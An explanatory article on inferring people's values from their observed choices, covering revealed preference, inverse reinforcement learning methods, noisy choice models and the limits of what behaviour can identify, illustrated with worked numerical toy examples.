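# Inferring human values from observed choices: simplicity priors and differences between people

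## What it means to infer values from choices

Inferring values from choices means watching what a person does and trying to work out what they want. Economists have done this since the 1930s under the name of revealed preference. Computer scientists took it up around 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), often to give a machine a goal that nobody has managed to write down by hand. Psychologists study it too, because people constantly infer each other's values. In all these fields, the problem is that the same choice can have several explanations.

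Suppose a person eats a slice of cake every evening and says they want to lose weight. They may like cake more than they would like being lighter, and not really mean what they say about their weight. They may care more about their weight but give in once the cake is in front of them. Or they may wrongly believe that one slice makes no difference. An observer who only counts slices can't tell these cases apart. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives a close parallel, a daily smoker who wishes to quit. A model can predict very well that this person will smoke tomorrow and still be wrong about what they value.

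### The basic terms, on the cake example

A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person values more. If someone can either eat cake and stay the same weight or skip the cake and lose weight, a utility function that assigns these outcomes 2 and 1 describes a person who would rather have the cake, while one that assigns them 1 and 2 describes a person who would rather be lighter.

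That is too simple for cake, though, because the choice comes round every evening and its effects build up slowly. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define by five parts. Here they are for the cake-eater, with numbers (and physiology) invented for illustration:

- States, the situations the person can be in: heavier or lighter.
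- Actions: eat the cake or skip it.
- Transition probabilities, which say where each action leads. Whoever eats is in the heavier state the next evening. Whoever skips stays lighter if they were lighter already, and if they were heavier they become lighter with probability 0.1.
- A reward function, which is a utility function broken into steps: 1 for each slice eaten, plus 2 for each evening spent in the lighter state.
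- A discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a slice tomorrow counts for nine-tenths of a slice tonight.

A policy is a rule that says what the person does in each state, so it describes their behaviour completely, including in states they never happen to reach. The value of a policy is the total reward it can be expected to bring, with later rewards discounted:

V = expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

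Suppose the person starts out heavier. Eating every evening is worth 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 that is 10, while skipping every evening is worth only about 9.5, because the lighter evenings come late. With γ = 0.99, eating is worth 100 and skipping about 182. So with the same reward function, an impatient person eats the cake and a patient person skips it.

Skipping the cake brings the patient person no reward that evening. They value it only for the lighter evenings that follow, which an observer inferring rewards from behaviour can easily miss. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) criticises work on IRL for conflating what people find rewarding in itself with what they value for its results. His example is a woman who gets a flu vaccination. An observer who concludes that she finds being vaccinated rewarding is wrong, because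 she wants to avoid the flu, and will also be unable to predict what else she would do to avoid it.

Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour to rewards. In the classical version, the observer knows every part of the MDP except the reward function, sees the policy or some behaviour, and looks for rewards that would explain it.

The answer is rarely a single reward function, so it helps to spread probability over the candidates. The prior is the probability that the observer gives each candidate before seeing any choices. The likelihood is the probability of the observed choice if that candidate were the true one, and the posterior is the observer's probability for the candidate afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For a utility function u and a choice c,

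P(u | c) = P(c | u) × P(u) / P(c)

Suppose there are two candidates for the cake-eater's values, "cake first" and "weight first", each with a prior of one half. A cake-first person eats the cake on 90% of evenings and a weight-first person on 20% (these numbers are invented too). After one evening with cake, the posterior for cake first is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. After a week of cake, the odds are more than 37,000 to 1 in favor of cake first.

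But now suppose that a weight-first person cannot resist a cake on the kitchen counter, and also eats it on 90% of evenings. The two likelihoods are then equal, so the posterior stays at one half however many evenings we observe. The record of slices is the same, but under this new assumption about how values turn into behaviour, it no longer provides any evidence about which values the person has. The person's remarks about weight are also evidence and might help, but using them requires a further assumption about when people mean what they say.

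The denominator, P(c), is the probability of the choice averaged over everything the person might value. Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, show why it matters with the example of a boxed lunch. Alice orders a box with an eggplant sandwich in it. If no other box had eggplant, she probably likes eggplant. If it was also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted the cookie. A choice that nearly anybody would make, such as four sweets over one, is very weak evidence that she likes any particular sweet. The researchers asked participants to rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for one item, and the rankings agreed with those of a model built on Bayes' rule. In a later experiment, participants did not expect other people to choose perfectly, which suggests that ordinary observers already allow for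 some error.

### From revealed preference to inverse reinforcement learning

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced revealed preference in 1938. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) explains that a consumer who buys one bundle of goods when another was affordable reveals a preference for the first. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that the same consumer not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Hendrik Houthakker extended this requirement in 1950 to chains of choices, which must not form a cycle. Both men assumed that the economist could observe what the consumer would buy at any prices. In 1967 Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption and worked out the exact condition under which a finite record of purchases fits some utility function.

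The cake-eater passes these tests. Suppose cake and fruit cost the same, and the person takes cake every evening and never fruit. A utility function that ranks cake above fruit fits this record. The person's regrets don't affect the result, because the tests check only whether the choices are consistent with each other. A habit that someone deplores can be as consistent as a considered taste.

These conditions are also strict about lapses. If the person takes fruit on one evening in ten, their choices violate the weak axiom. Afriat's slightly looser condition allows these choices, but only by treating the person as indifferent between cake and fruit, an odd description of someone who picks cake nine times out of ten.

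Random utility models deal with this by letting choices vary. Each option's utility has a part that the analyst can model and a part that the analyst cannot see, and the person picks the option with the highest total. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) contrasts two readings of the unseen part. In the psychological tradition of Louis Thurstone (1927) and Duncan Luce (1959), choice is itself random. For the economist Daniel McFadden (1974), people choose deterministically, and their choices only appear random because the analyst lacks information. On Luce's reading, the fruit evening happened by chance, while on McFadden's the person had a reason, perhaps a toothache, that the analyst didn't know about.

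McFadden mostly wanted to predict what populations would do, such as how many people would travel by car and how many by bus. In Access Magazine, he attributes choice probabilities to differences in people's tastes, with more people reaching the point where they switch as the price of an option rises.

Inverse reinforcement learning applies the same idea to sequences of choices. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998 in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it the form that most later work starts from, which is to find the reward function of a Markov decision process (MDP) given observed, optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had in mind scientists who want to know what reward function a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising, and engineers who want an artificial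 agent to learn a task from someone already good at it.

Econometricians had meanwhile been estimating preferences from sequences of choices, using dynamic discrete choice models. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that econometrics and inverse reinforcement learning independently arrived at much the same mathematics. They describe MDPs as dynamic versions of random utility models.

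### Why not just copy the behaviour?

Imitation learning is an easier way to get a machine to act as a person does than inferring the person's values. It records what the person did in each situation and trains the machine to do the same, without assuming that the person was pursuing anything. Inferring values is therefore worth the extra trouble only if it offers something that imitation doesn't.

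It does so most clearly in situations that are not in the record. For the impatient cake-eater, with γ = 0.9, the best policy is to eat the cake when heavier and skip it when lighter, because someone who is already lighter has an immediate benefit to lose. (In the lighter state, skipping from then on is worth 20, while eating, and so falling back into the old habit, is worth 12.) The observer has only seen the heavier state, where the person always eats. If an illness leaves the person lighter, a machine that copies the record will keep serving cake, whereas one that has the reward function can calculate that it should stop.

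Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that even a slight change in the environment can make a learned policy useless, while the reward function usually still applies. They cite work in which researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight, then used the resulting reward function to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Economists infer preferences to predict the effects of government policy. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and has rarely changed the rate, so past behaviour alone is little guide to what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues, who estimated Danish car owners' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. In the simulation, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol left most citizens better off and cut emissions. The forecast's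 accuracy depends on how well the study estimated those preferences.

The claim that values carry over has a limit. De Font-Reaulx points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom but has never had occasion to show it, so a reward function fitted to his behaviour might not include this value. He proposes inferring such values from other values the person has shown, such as a wish to stay healthy, which again requires more than a record of actions.

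The other reason to infer a person's values is to serve them better than the person's own choices do. A perfect copy of the cake-eater would eat cake every evening, whichever explanation is true. In an example from Evans and colleagues, an agent walks through a small grid of streets on three occasions, and eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Under a standard model, these choices imply that the agent prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' model allows for temptation, where the agent sets out for the café but gives in when it passes the doughnut shop, and it gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. That is only slightly better than even, but a helper who acted on it would plan a route that avoids the doughnut shop. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines helpfulness in terms of the human's values, with a robot that earns the same reward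 as the human but does not know at first what that reward is.

Because the method tries to do better than the person, it can also do harm. Suppose the cake-eater loves cake, but the helper wrongly infers that weight comes first and hides the cake. The copying machine, which just serves the cake, would have helped more. Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it matters a great deal whether the inferred preferences are the true ones if the aim is to learn what somebody wants, but not much if the aim is only to imitate, as long as the preferences help the imitation. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of errors, so they ask how much error an inference can tolerate.

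### What the observer has to decide

Anyone who wants to infer values from behaviour must first settle on a choice model, a prior, and a way to treat differences between people.

A choice model is the assumed link from a utility or reward function to the probability of each choice. In the cake example, it was the pair of figures, 90% and 20%, and changing one of them cancelled out a week of evidence. Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. A weaker and very common assumption is that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose each option with probability proportional to an exponential of its value, so they choose better options more often. Neither assumption allows for someone who reliably does what they regret. A person's planner is the complete map from their reward function to their policy, including every bias and limit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to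 infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong ask what an observer can learn without knowing in advance how rational the person is.

The prior matters because many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the choice model is fixed. Ng and Russell already treated this as a key issue. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes eating cake every evening optimal, along with every other behaviour. The prior has to rule out such candidates or give them less weight. It may draw on ordinary knowledge, such as the fact that more people like cookies than like eggplant, or on a general preference for simple explanations. The most general form of that preference is the universal prior, which weights hypotheses by the length of the shortest program that produces them.

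Differences between people become a problem when the choices come from more than one person. Suppose the cake record covers two flatmates who are at home on alternate evenings, and the observer doesn't know who was in. One eats the cake on nine evenings out of ten and the other on only one. The pooled record shows cake eaten on half of all evenings, so a single utility function fitted to it describes someone who hardly cares either way, which is true of neither flatmate. With a record of who was at home and enough evenings from both, the observer could fit a separate utility function to each. With only a few evenings each, it may work better to estimate how tastes vary across many people, as McFadden did with travellers, and use that spread as the starting point for each flatmate.

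## Turning choices into probabilities over utility functions

An observer who has assumed how values lead to behaviour still needs a method for inferring values from behaviour. Existing methods differ mainly in how they treat suboptimal choices and in which reward function they pick when many would fit. The oldest method in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that every choice is optimal.

### Optimal behaviour as a list of inequalities

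In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell begin by describing every reward function under which a given policy is optimal. If the policy is optimal, then in each state the person's action must lead to at least as much value as any other action would. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. The current reward is then the same whatever the person does, so it drops out of the comparison. For each state s and each alternative action a, what remains is

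Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(s) is the action the person takes in s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, V(s′) is the value of following the same policy from s′, and the sums run over all possible next states. For a fixed policy, V is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Standard software solves systems of such inequalities quickly.

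Suppose someone eats the cake every evening, whether heavier or lighter, and the observer considers only rewards for weight. Eating always leads to the heavier state, so the inequalities reduce to the requirement that the reward for being heavier be at least as large as the reward for being lighter. The observer would conclude that this person doesn't mind being heavy and may even like it. If the person simply enjoys cake, that conclusion is wrong, and more observations won't correct it because the observer didn't include the taste of cake among the possible rewards.

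Even with the right list, the inequalities allow far too many sets of rewards, including equal rewards for everything. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards that make the person's behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. They add up, over all states, how far the value of the person's action exceeds that of the other actions, and choose the rewards that maximise this total, called the margin. The rewards would grow without limit unless the analyst caps them, and the analyst can also subtract a penalty proportional to their size, so that most states end up with no reward (lecture slides, Brown University, 2024).

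With rewards capped at −1 and 1 and a small penalty, the cake-eater's inferred rewards are 1 for heavier and −1 for lighter, the strongest preference for being heavy that the caps allow. With a penalty above 1.1 per unit of reward, both inferred rewards are zero. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the penalty the analyst chose.

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, return to the formulation because it is convex, meaning that a solver can't get stuck at a solution that is best only among nearby ones. They note that most existing approaches are not convex, which is a problem where results have to be robust and reproducible.

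Margins work badly, though, when people choose inconsistently. If someone orders salad on seven evenings out of ten and a burger on the other three, treating every choice as optimal implies that they are indifferent between the two, as it did with cake and fruit, so the margin is zero. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that quite often in practice no reward function makes the behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives, because either the behaviour is imperfect or the model leaves out something the person was responding to.

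### Letting choices be noisy

The usual remedy is to assume that people are Boltzmann-rational. Skalse and Abate give the formula for a sequential problem:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′))

Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward, and the sum runs over all available actions. The logit constant β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best action.

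For a single dinner there is no future to worry about. If d is the utility of salad minus the utility of a burger, the formula reduces to

P(salad) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βd))

Suppose that d can only be +1, 0 or −1, that the observer considers these three candidates equally likely beforehand, and that β = 1. The person picks salad at 7 of 10 dinners. If p is the probability of salad under a candidate, the probability of this record under that candidate is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. The omitted factor, which accounts for the order of the dinners, is the same for all three candidates. Dividing each candidate's result by the sum of all three gives its posterior probability.

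| Utility difference d | Probability of salad | Probability of the record | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.731 | 0.00217 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.00098 | 0.31 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 0.00004 | 0.01 |

Choosing salad at seven of ten dinners is about as close as ten dinners can come to what d = +1 predicts. The observer should still put nearly a third of the probability on indifference (d = 0), because someone choosing at random could easily pick salad seven times in ten. With 70 salads in 100 dinners, the odds in favour of d = +1 over d = 0 rise from about 2 to 1 to about 3,000 to 1.

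### Why the constant and the scale cannot be separated

In the formula for the dinner, β and d appear only as a product. A record with 70% salad fits best when βd is about 0.85, which could mean β = 1 and d = 0.85, β = 10 and d = 0.085, or β = 0.1 and d = 8.5. The second pair of values describes someone who hardly cares what they eat but chooses very precisely, while the third describes someone who cares a great deal but chooses sloppily. Observing more dinners won't distinguish them, because the probability of each choice depends only on βd.

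Analysts therefore usually set the constant to 1, which measures utility in units of the person's own noise. Comparisons within one set of estimates remain valid. If the estimates of a driver's dislike of left turns and of delay are both off by the same factor, they still give the right number of seconds the driver would give up to avoid a left turn. Ziebart and colleagues report their taxi driver results this way, expressing drivers' dislike of turns and road types in seconds. The estimates don't directly show which of two people cares more about something, because each person has their own level of noise.

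The constant does matter once the observer has committed to a scale, as the three candidates for d do. Here are the posteriors for the same seven salads in ten under higher constants:

| Assumed constant β | Salad better (+1) | Indifferent (0) | Burger better (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.93 | less than 0.000001 |

An observer who assumes too high a constant reads too much into every choice. If the person orders salad at the first dinner, the probability that they prefer burgers should be 0.18 if the constant is really 1, but an observer who assumes 3 puts it at 0.03. Someone with β = 3 who preferred salad by a full unit would order it 95% of the time, so this observer also wrongly treats three burgers in ten dinners as strong evidence against that preference.

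More data makes this worse. With 70 salads in 100 dinners, the observer who assumes a constant of 3 gets odds of more than 100 billion to 1 in favour of indifference over +1, although the same record earlier gave odds of 3,000 to 1 in favour of +1. The false certainty comes from fixing both the constant and the scale and getting one of them wrong. An observer who allowed d to take any value would avoid this error. They would estimate d at 0.28 instead of 0.85 and predict the person's dinners just as well.

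### Sampling reward functions

Three candidates are easy to list. A problem with hundreds of states has a reward to fill in for each of them, and the possible combinations are endless. Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning for such cases in 2007. For a reward function R and a record D of states and actions, the posterior is

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β Q*(s, a; R)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′; R))

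where the product runs over every state and action in the record. This is the dinner calculation again, except that each Q* now depends on the whole reward function through everything that might happen later. To find it, the observer has to solve the MDP.

Nobody can add up the right-hand side over all possible reward functions, so Ramachandran and Amir draw a sample from the posterior by a method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. In its simplest form it goes like this:

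1. Start with any reward function, solve the MDP, and compute the right-hand side above.
2. Change the rewards slightly at random, and do the same for the new version.
3. If the new version scores higher, move to it. If it scores lower, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two scores, and otherwise stay put.
4. Write down the current reward function and go back to step 2.

In the salad example, a proposed move from 0 to +1 is always accepted. The reverse move is accepted 45% of the time, and a move from +1 to −1 only 2% of the time. In the long run, the chain therefore spends about 68% of its steps at +1, which matches the posterior computed above. The calculation doesn't need the unknown total because it cancels out of the ratio.

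The method produces a long list of reward functions, in which the more probable ones appear more often. A helper deciding whether to stock the fridge with lettuce can use the list to see both the average preference for salad, 0.67, and the 31% chance that the person doesn't care. The method is slow because each step requires solving the MDP again.

According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir proved that, in Bayesian terms, Ng and Russell's margin-based procedure returns the most probable reward function under a Laplacian prior, which concentrates probability near zero. Anyone who used it was therefore assuming, perhaps without noticing, that most things carry no reward.

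### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues describe each path through the environment by its features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. They assume that a path's reward is θ·f, the sum of its feature counts f weighted by θ, and fit the model so that its average feature counts match the person's. Gleave and Toyer (2022) justify this target in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, a machine that matches the person's averages earns the same true reward as the person, even if nobody learns the weights.

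But many different ways of behaving have the same averages. Suppose the menu has two salads and one burger, the only feature is whether a dish is a salad, and the person orders a salad 70% of the time. Always ordering the first salad on those evenings would match, and so would always ordering the second. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, the one that is as spread out as the averages permit. Here it gives 35% to each salad and 30% to the burger. In general, it takes the form

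P(path) = exp(θ·f) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and better paths are exponentially more so. Arora and Doshi describe such a distribution as making minimal commitments beyond the constraints.

The weight on salad is only 0.15 here, compared with 0.85 when the menu had one salad and one burger. With two salads among three dishes, someone choosing at random would order salad 67% of the time, so 70% hardly shows a preference. The inferred weight therefore depends on what the observer counts as a separate option.

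The weights are fitted by repeated correction. With a weight of zero, the model for the original two-dish menu predicts five salads in ten. The person ordered seven, so the procedure raises the weight and predicts again until the numbers match. On a road network, each prediction takes two passes. The first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, and the second works forwards from the start to find how often the driver will use each road. The fitted weights also make the observed paths most probable, so maximum entropy and maximum likelihood give the same result.

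Ziebart and colleagues tested this on GPS data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles. The road map had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route. On 53% of 7,403 held-out trips, the model's most likely route shared at least 90% of its length with the real one. The figure was about 51% for a Boltzmann-rational model, 47% for a margin method, and 43% for predicting the fastest route. These are modest gains in predicting routes. The researchers didn't check the weights against what any driver said they cared about, and they fitted one set of weights to all 25.

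When actions have uncertain results, the spread of paths in the 2008 version includes luck as well as choice, and Rawat and Rust note that maximising this spread makes the model too risk-seeking. Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum causal entropy IRL, which counts only the randomness in the person's own actions.

### Noise as error or as hidden reasons

Maximum entropy and Boltzmann rationality look almost the same for a single choice, such as what to have for dinner. They differ when one choice leads to another, as an example from Ziebart and colleagues shows. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One is separate from the start, while the other two share their first stretch and then fork. Maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. A Boltzmann-rational driver compares only the two initial directions, finds them equally good, and takes each half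 the time, so the separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

This changes the inferred values. Suppose a driver splits their trips evenly among the three routes. A maximum entropy model implies that they like all three equally. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a constant of 1 would expect a driver who liked the routes equally to take the separate route half the time. Since this driver takes it only a third of the time, the observer will conclude that they find it worse by 0.69.

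In economists' dynamic discrete choice models, which John Rust built on McFadden's random utility model in the 1980s, the reward for an action is r(s, a) + ε(a), where only the person sees ε. If the ε are independent draws from a particular bell-like distribution, the extreme value distribution with scale σ, the probability of each action is again an exponential formula:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

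So σ plays the same role as 1/β. But unlike the Q* of Bayesian IRL, this Q includes the benefit of being able to respond to future values of ε. A driver who reaches the fork will see which branch is clear that day, so having two branches is worth σ ln 2 more than having one. With σ = 1 that is 0.69, the same as the gap two paragraphs ago, so the economists' model also gives each route a probability of one third.

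Rawat and Rust show that, under these assumptions, maximum causal entropy IRL and dynamic discrete choice are nearly the same model. They differ mostly in how they interpret variation in a person's choices. Economists follow McFadden in attributing it to reasons the observer can't see. The machine-learning version gives the person a bonus for behaving unpredictably, though Rawat and Rust find it hard to say why anyone would want that. By their account, Bayesian IRL treats the variation as error, so each fork in the road is another chance for the driver to make a mistake. Which interpretation is right depends on the driver, and the choice records alone may not settle the question, but the choice of interpretation affects what the observer believes the driver values.

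The fitting procedures are also similar. Rust's nested fixed point algorithm tries a set of reward parameters, solves the MDP, computes how probable the observed choices are, and adjusts the parameters. Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller's 1993 method avoids solving the MDP for every trial set by estimating the choice probabilities directly from the data and using them to calculate future values. Economists, too, have sampled from posteriors, since at least 2009. Machine learning has worked at a larger scale. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 Google Maps study that fitted 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported routes 16–24% better by its own measure of quality.

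### Bounding the errors without modelling them

All of these noisy models require a formula for how often people choose the worse option. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does not use one. For each person, the observer specifies a bound, ε (different from the economists' ε), on how much value that person's behaviour loses compared with the best policy. The method returns the set of all reward functions under which nobody loses more than their bound, without assigning probabilities to them.

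A bound on lost value needs a scale, so Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. For the dinners, this keeps d between −1 and 1. Someone who orders salad seven times in ten loses 0.3 × d per dinner if salad is better, and 0.7 × |d| if the burger is better. With a declared bound of 0.1, d can be anything from −0.14 to 0.33. Adding a second person with the same values, who orders salad nine times in ten and has a bound of 0.05, narrows the range to between −0.06 and 0.33, without assuming that either person chooses optimally.

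Kim and colleagues prove that adding people to the data can only shrink the set of rewards, and that under certain conditions it shrinks to rewards that make the truly best policy optimal, even if nobody in the data comes close to following that policy. They also construct cases in which a maximum entropy estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount. Likelihood methods tend to assign a high reward to whatever people do often, so they make errors when people often make the same mistake.

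However, the bounds have to be right. If the first person values only salad, so that d = 1, they lose 0.3 per dinner, and a declared bound of 0.1 excludes the true value. The observer would have no sign of the error, because many other values remain in the set. A skill rating might supply a reasonable bound for a task like driving, but it is harder to see how anyone would know how much a diner is losing by the diner's own standards before knowing those standards. The method also assumes that the people in the data share one reward function and differ only in how well they pursue it. Finally, d = 0 stays in the set whatever anyone orders, because an indifferent person loses nothing by choosing badly, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to exclude it.

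## Finding what the choices cannot tell apart

The indifferent diner, who loses nothing by ordering badly, is one case of a wider problem. Even if the observer has the right choice model and enough data to know exactly what the person does in every state, many reward functions will still fit, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. Researchers then call the person's reward function partially identifiable. How much ambiguity remains depends on how the person chooses, and it matters for some uses of the inferred reward function but not others.

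Part of the ambiguity is only a matter of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents who act optimally and whose rewards depend only on the state. They prove that such an agent behaves the same in every environment if we multiply all its rewards by a positive number α and add a constant c:

R′(s) = αR(s) + c

Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore describe the same preferences as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh rescale every reward function so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1.

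Constant rewards are a harder case because they make every behaviour optimal, so no number of experiments can rule them out. Amin and Singh therefore only require a method to be right about agents who care about something. Noisy choice models are more helpful here, since a Boltzmann-rational person who cared about nothing would pick every option equally often.

Adding a constant to the reward leaves the person's choices unchanged only when the problem goes on forever. If the person can end it, say by leaving a party, an extra unit of reward per minute gives them a reason to stay.

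### Moving reward along a path

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that a much larger set of changes leaves optimal behaviour alone. Give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for each step from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. In an invented example, someone walks home from the office through a park. They get no reward for reaching the park and 10 for getting home, and their discount factor is 0.9. The park has a potential of 5, and everywhere else has a potential of 0.

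| | Office to park | Park to home | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0 | 10 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 |
| Change | +0.9 × 5 = +4.5 | −5 | 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0 |
| Shaped reward | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 |

The person could also take a bus straight home from the office, but it is worth 8 under both reward functions, so they walk in both cases. On a longer route, the potential of each state along the way is added at one step and subtracted at the next, so only the starting state's potential remains. The total reward of every route from the same start therefore changes by the same amount, and the best route is the same under both reward functions.

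But the two reward functions describe different people. One only wants to get home, while the other seems to enjoy the park nearly as much as home. As with the flu vaccination, behaviour alone doesn't settle which description is right. Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is simply the logarithm of how often the person takes it:

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

For someone who maximises causal entropy (with the constant set to 1), this reward function fits any behaviour perfectly. All of an act's value comes from its immediate reward, and what happens afterwards adds nothing.

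### Spreading reward over uncertain outcomes

When an action can lead to several states, the observer can also shift reward between those states. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this S′-redistribution. It permits any change from R₁ to R₂ that keeps the average the same for every state and action:

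Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′)

The cake-eater becomes lighter with probability 0.1 after skipping the cake. In the original example, skipping while heavier brought no reward of its own. Suppose instead that the person enjoys an evening of restraint that leaves their weight unchanged (a reward of 1) but dreads getting lighter, because none of their clothes will fit (a reward of −9). The average reward for skipping is still 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0, so this person behaves exactly like the original one. Rewards for impossible steps can take any value without affecting behavior. Nobody in the example gets lighter by eating cake, so the observer can't learn how the person would feel about it.

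### What each kind of behaviour leaves open

Skalse and colleagues work out exactly which changes are invisible under the common choice models. For an optimal person, a new reward function R₂ leads to the same behaviour whenever there is some function Ψ that satisfies

Σ P(s′ | s, a) [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Here Ψ is the value function that goes with the new rewards. The observer may pick any Ψ they like, choose rewards that make the person's own actions reach it, and make all other actions as bad as they please. Optimal behaviour therefore shows which actions are best but not by how much. (The result assumes that a person with several equally good actions takes each of them sometimes. Under that assumption, someone who never takes a certain action can't be indifferent.)

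If the person is Boltzmann-rational or maximises causal entropy, and the observer knows the constant β, only potential shaping and redistribution remain.

| Change to the reward function | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational or maximum causal entropy, β known |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by a positive number | invisible | visible |
| Make a rejected option even worse | invisible | visible |
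| Potential shaping | invisible | invisible |
| Redistribution across next states | invisible | invisible |

Someone who sometimes errs can reveal more about their values than someone who never does. If a diner who never errs always orders salad over a burger, we learn only that they prefer salad. If a diner who sometimes errs orders salad 70% of the time, and β = 1, we can also infer that its reward is 0.85 higher than the burger's. The size of this difference comes entirely from the assumed formula for the noise, and if β is unknown, we can't determine the scale of the rewards.

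These results also assume the observer knows what the person would do everywhere. An observer who sees only the person's actual path learns nothing about places the person can't reach. If the person acts optimally, the observer also learns little about reachable places the person avoids, except that going there can't be worth more than what the person does instead.

### Harmless for one use and harmful for another

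The changes in the table don't matter to someone who only wants the best policy for the same person in the same environment, because none of them alters that policy. Skalse and colleagues generalize this into a test in which ambiguity is harmless for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data give the same answer there.

Even a small change in how the rewards are used can fail the test. Suppose a friend with a car can drop our walker at the office or at the park. Under the original rewards, the park is the better starting point, with a value of 10 to the office's 9. Under the shaped rewards, the office is better, by 9 to 5, because shaping lowers the value of starting in a state by that state's potential.

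Predictions can be even more wrong in a new environment. Suppose the path to the park closes, and anyone who tries it ends up back at the office. The walker will take the bus. But an observer who inferred the shaped rewards may have recorded the 4.5 as a reward for setting out towards the park. They will calculate that setting out again and again is worth 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45, and predict that the person keeps trying the closed path. Rawat and Rust warn about the same mistake with a self-driving car that learns its rewards in city traffic and then drives in the countryside.

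The observer could avoid this error by tying the 4.5 to arriving in the park. Potential shaping in that form is harmless in any environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. But once rewards can depend on where an action leads, redistribution becomes possible, and it doesn't carry over to new environments either. Suppose a better diet raises the cake-eater's chance of getting lighter from 0.1 to 0.2. The observer can't tell whether they have been watching the original impatient person or the one who dreads new clothes, and the two now choose differently. The impatient person stops eating cake, because skipping it is now worth 12.9 against 10 for eating it. The person who dreads new clothes gets only 9.3 from skipping, so they keep eating cake.

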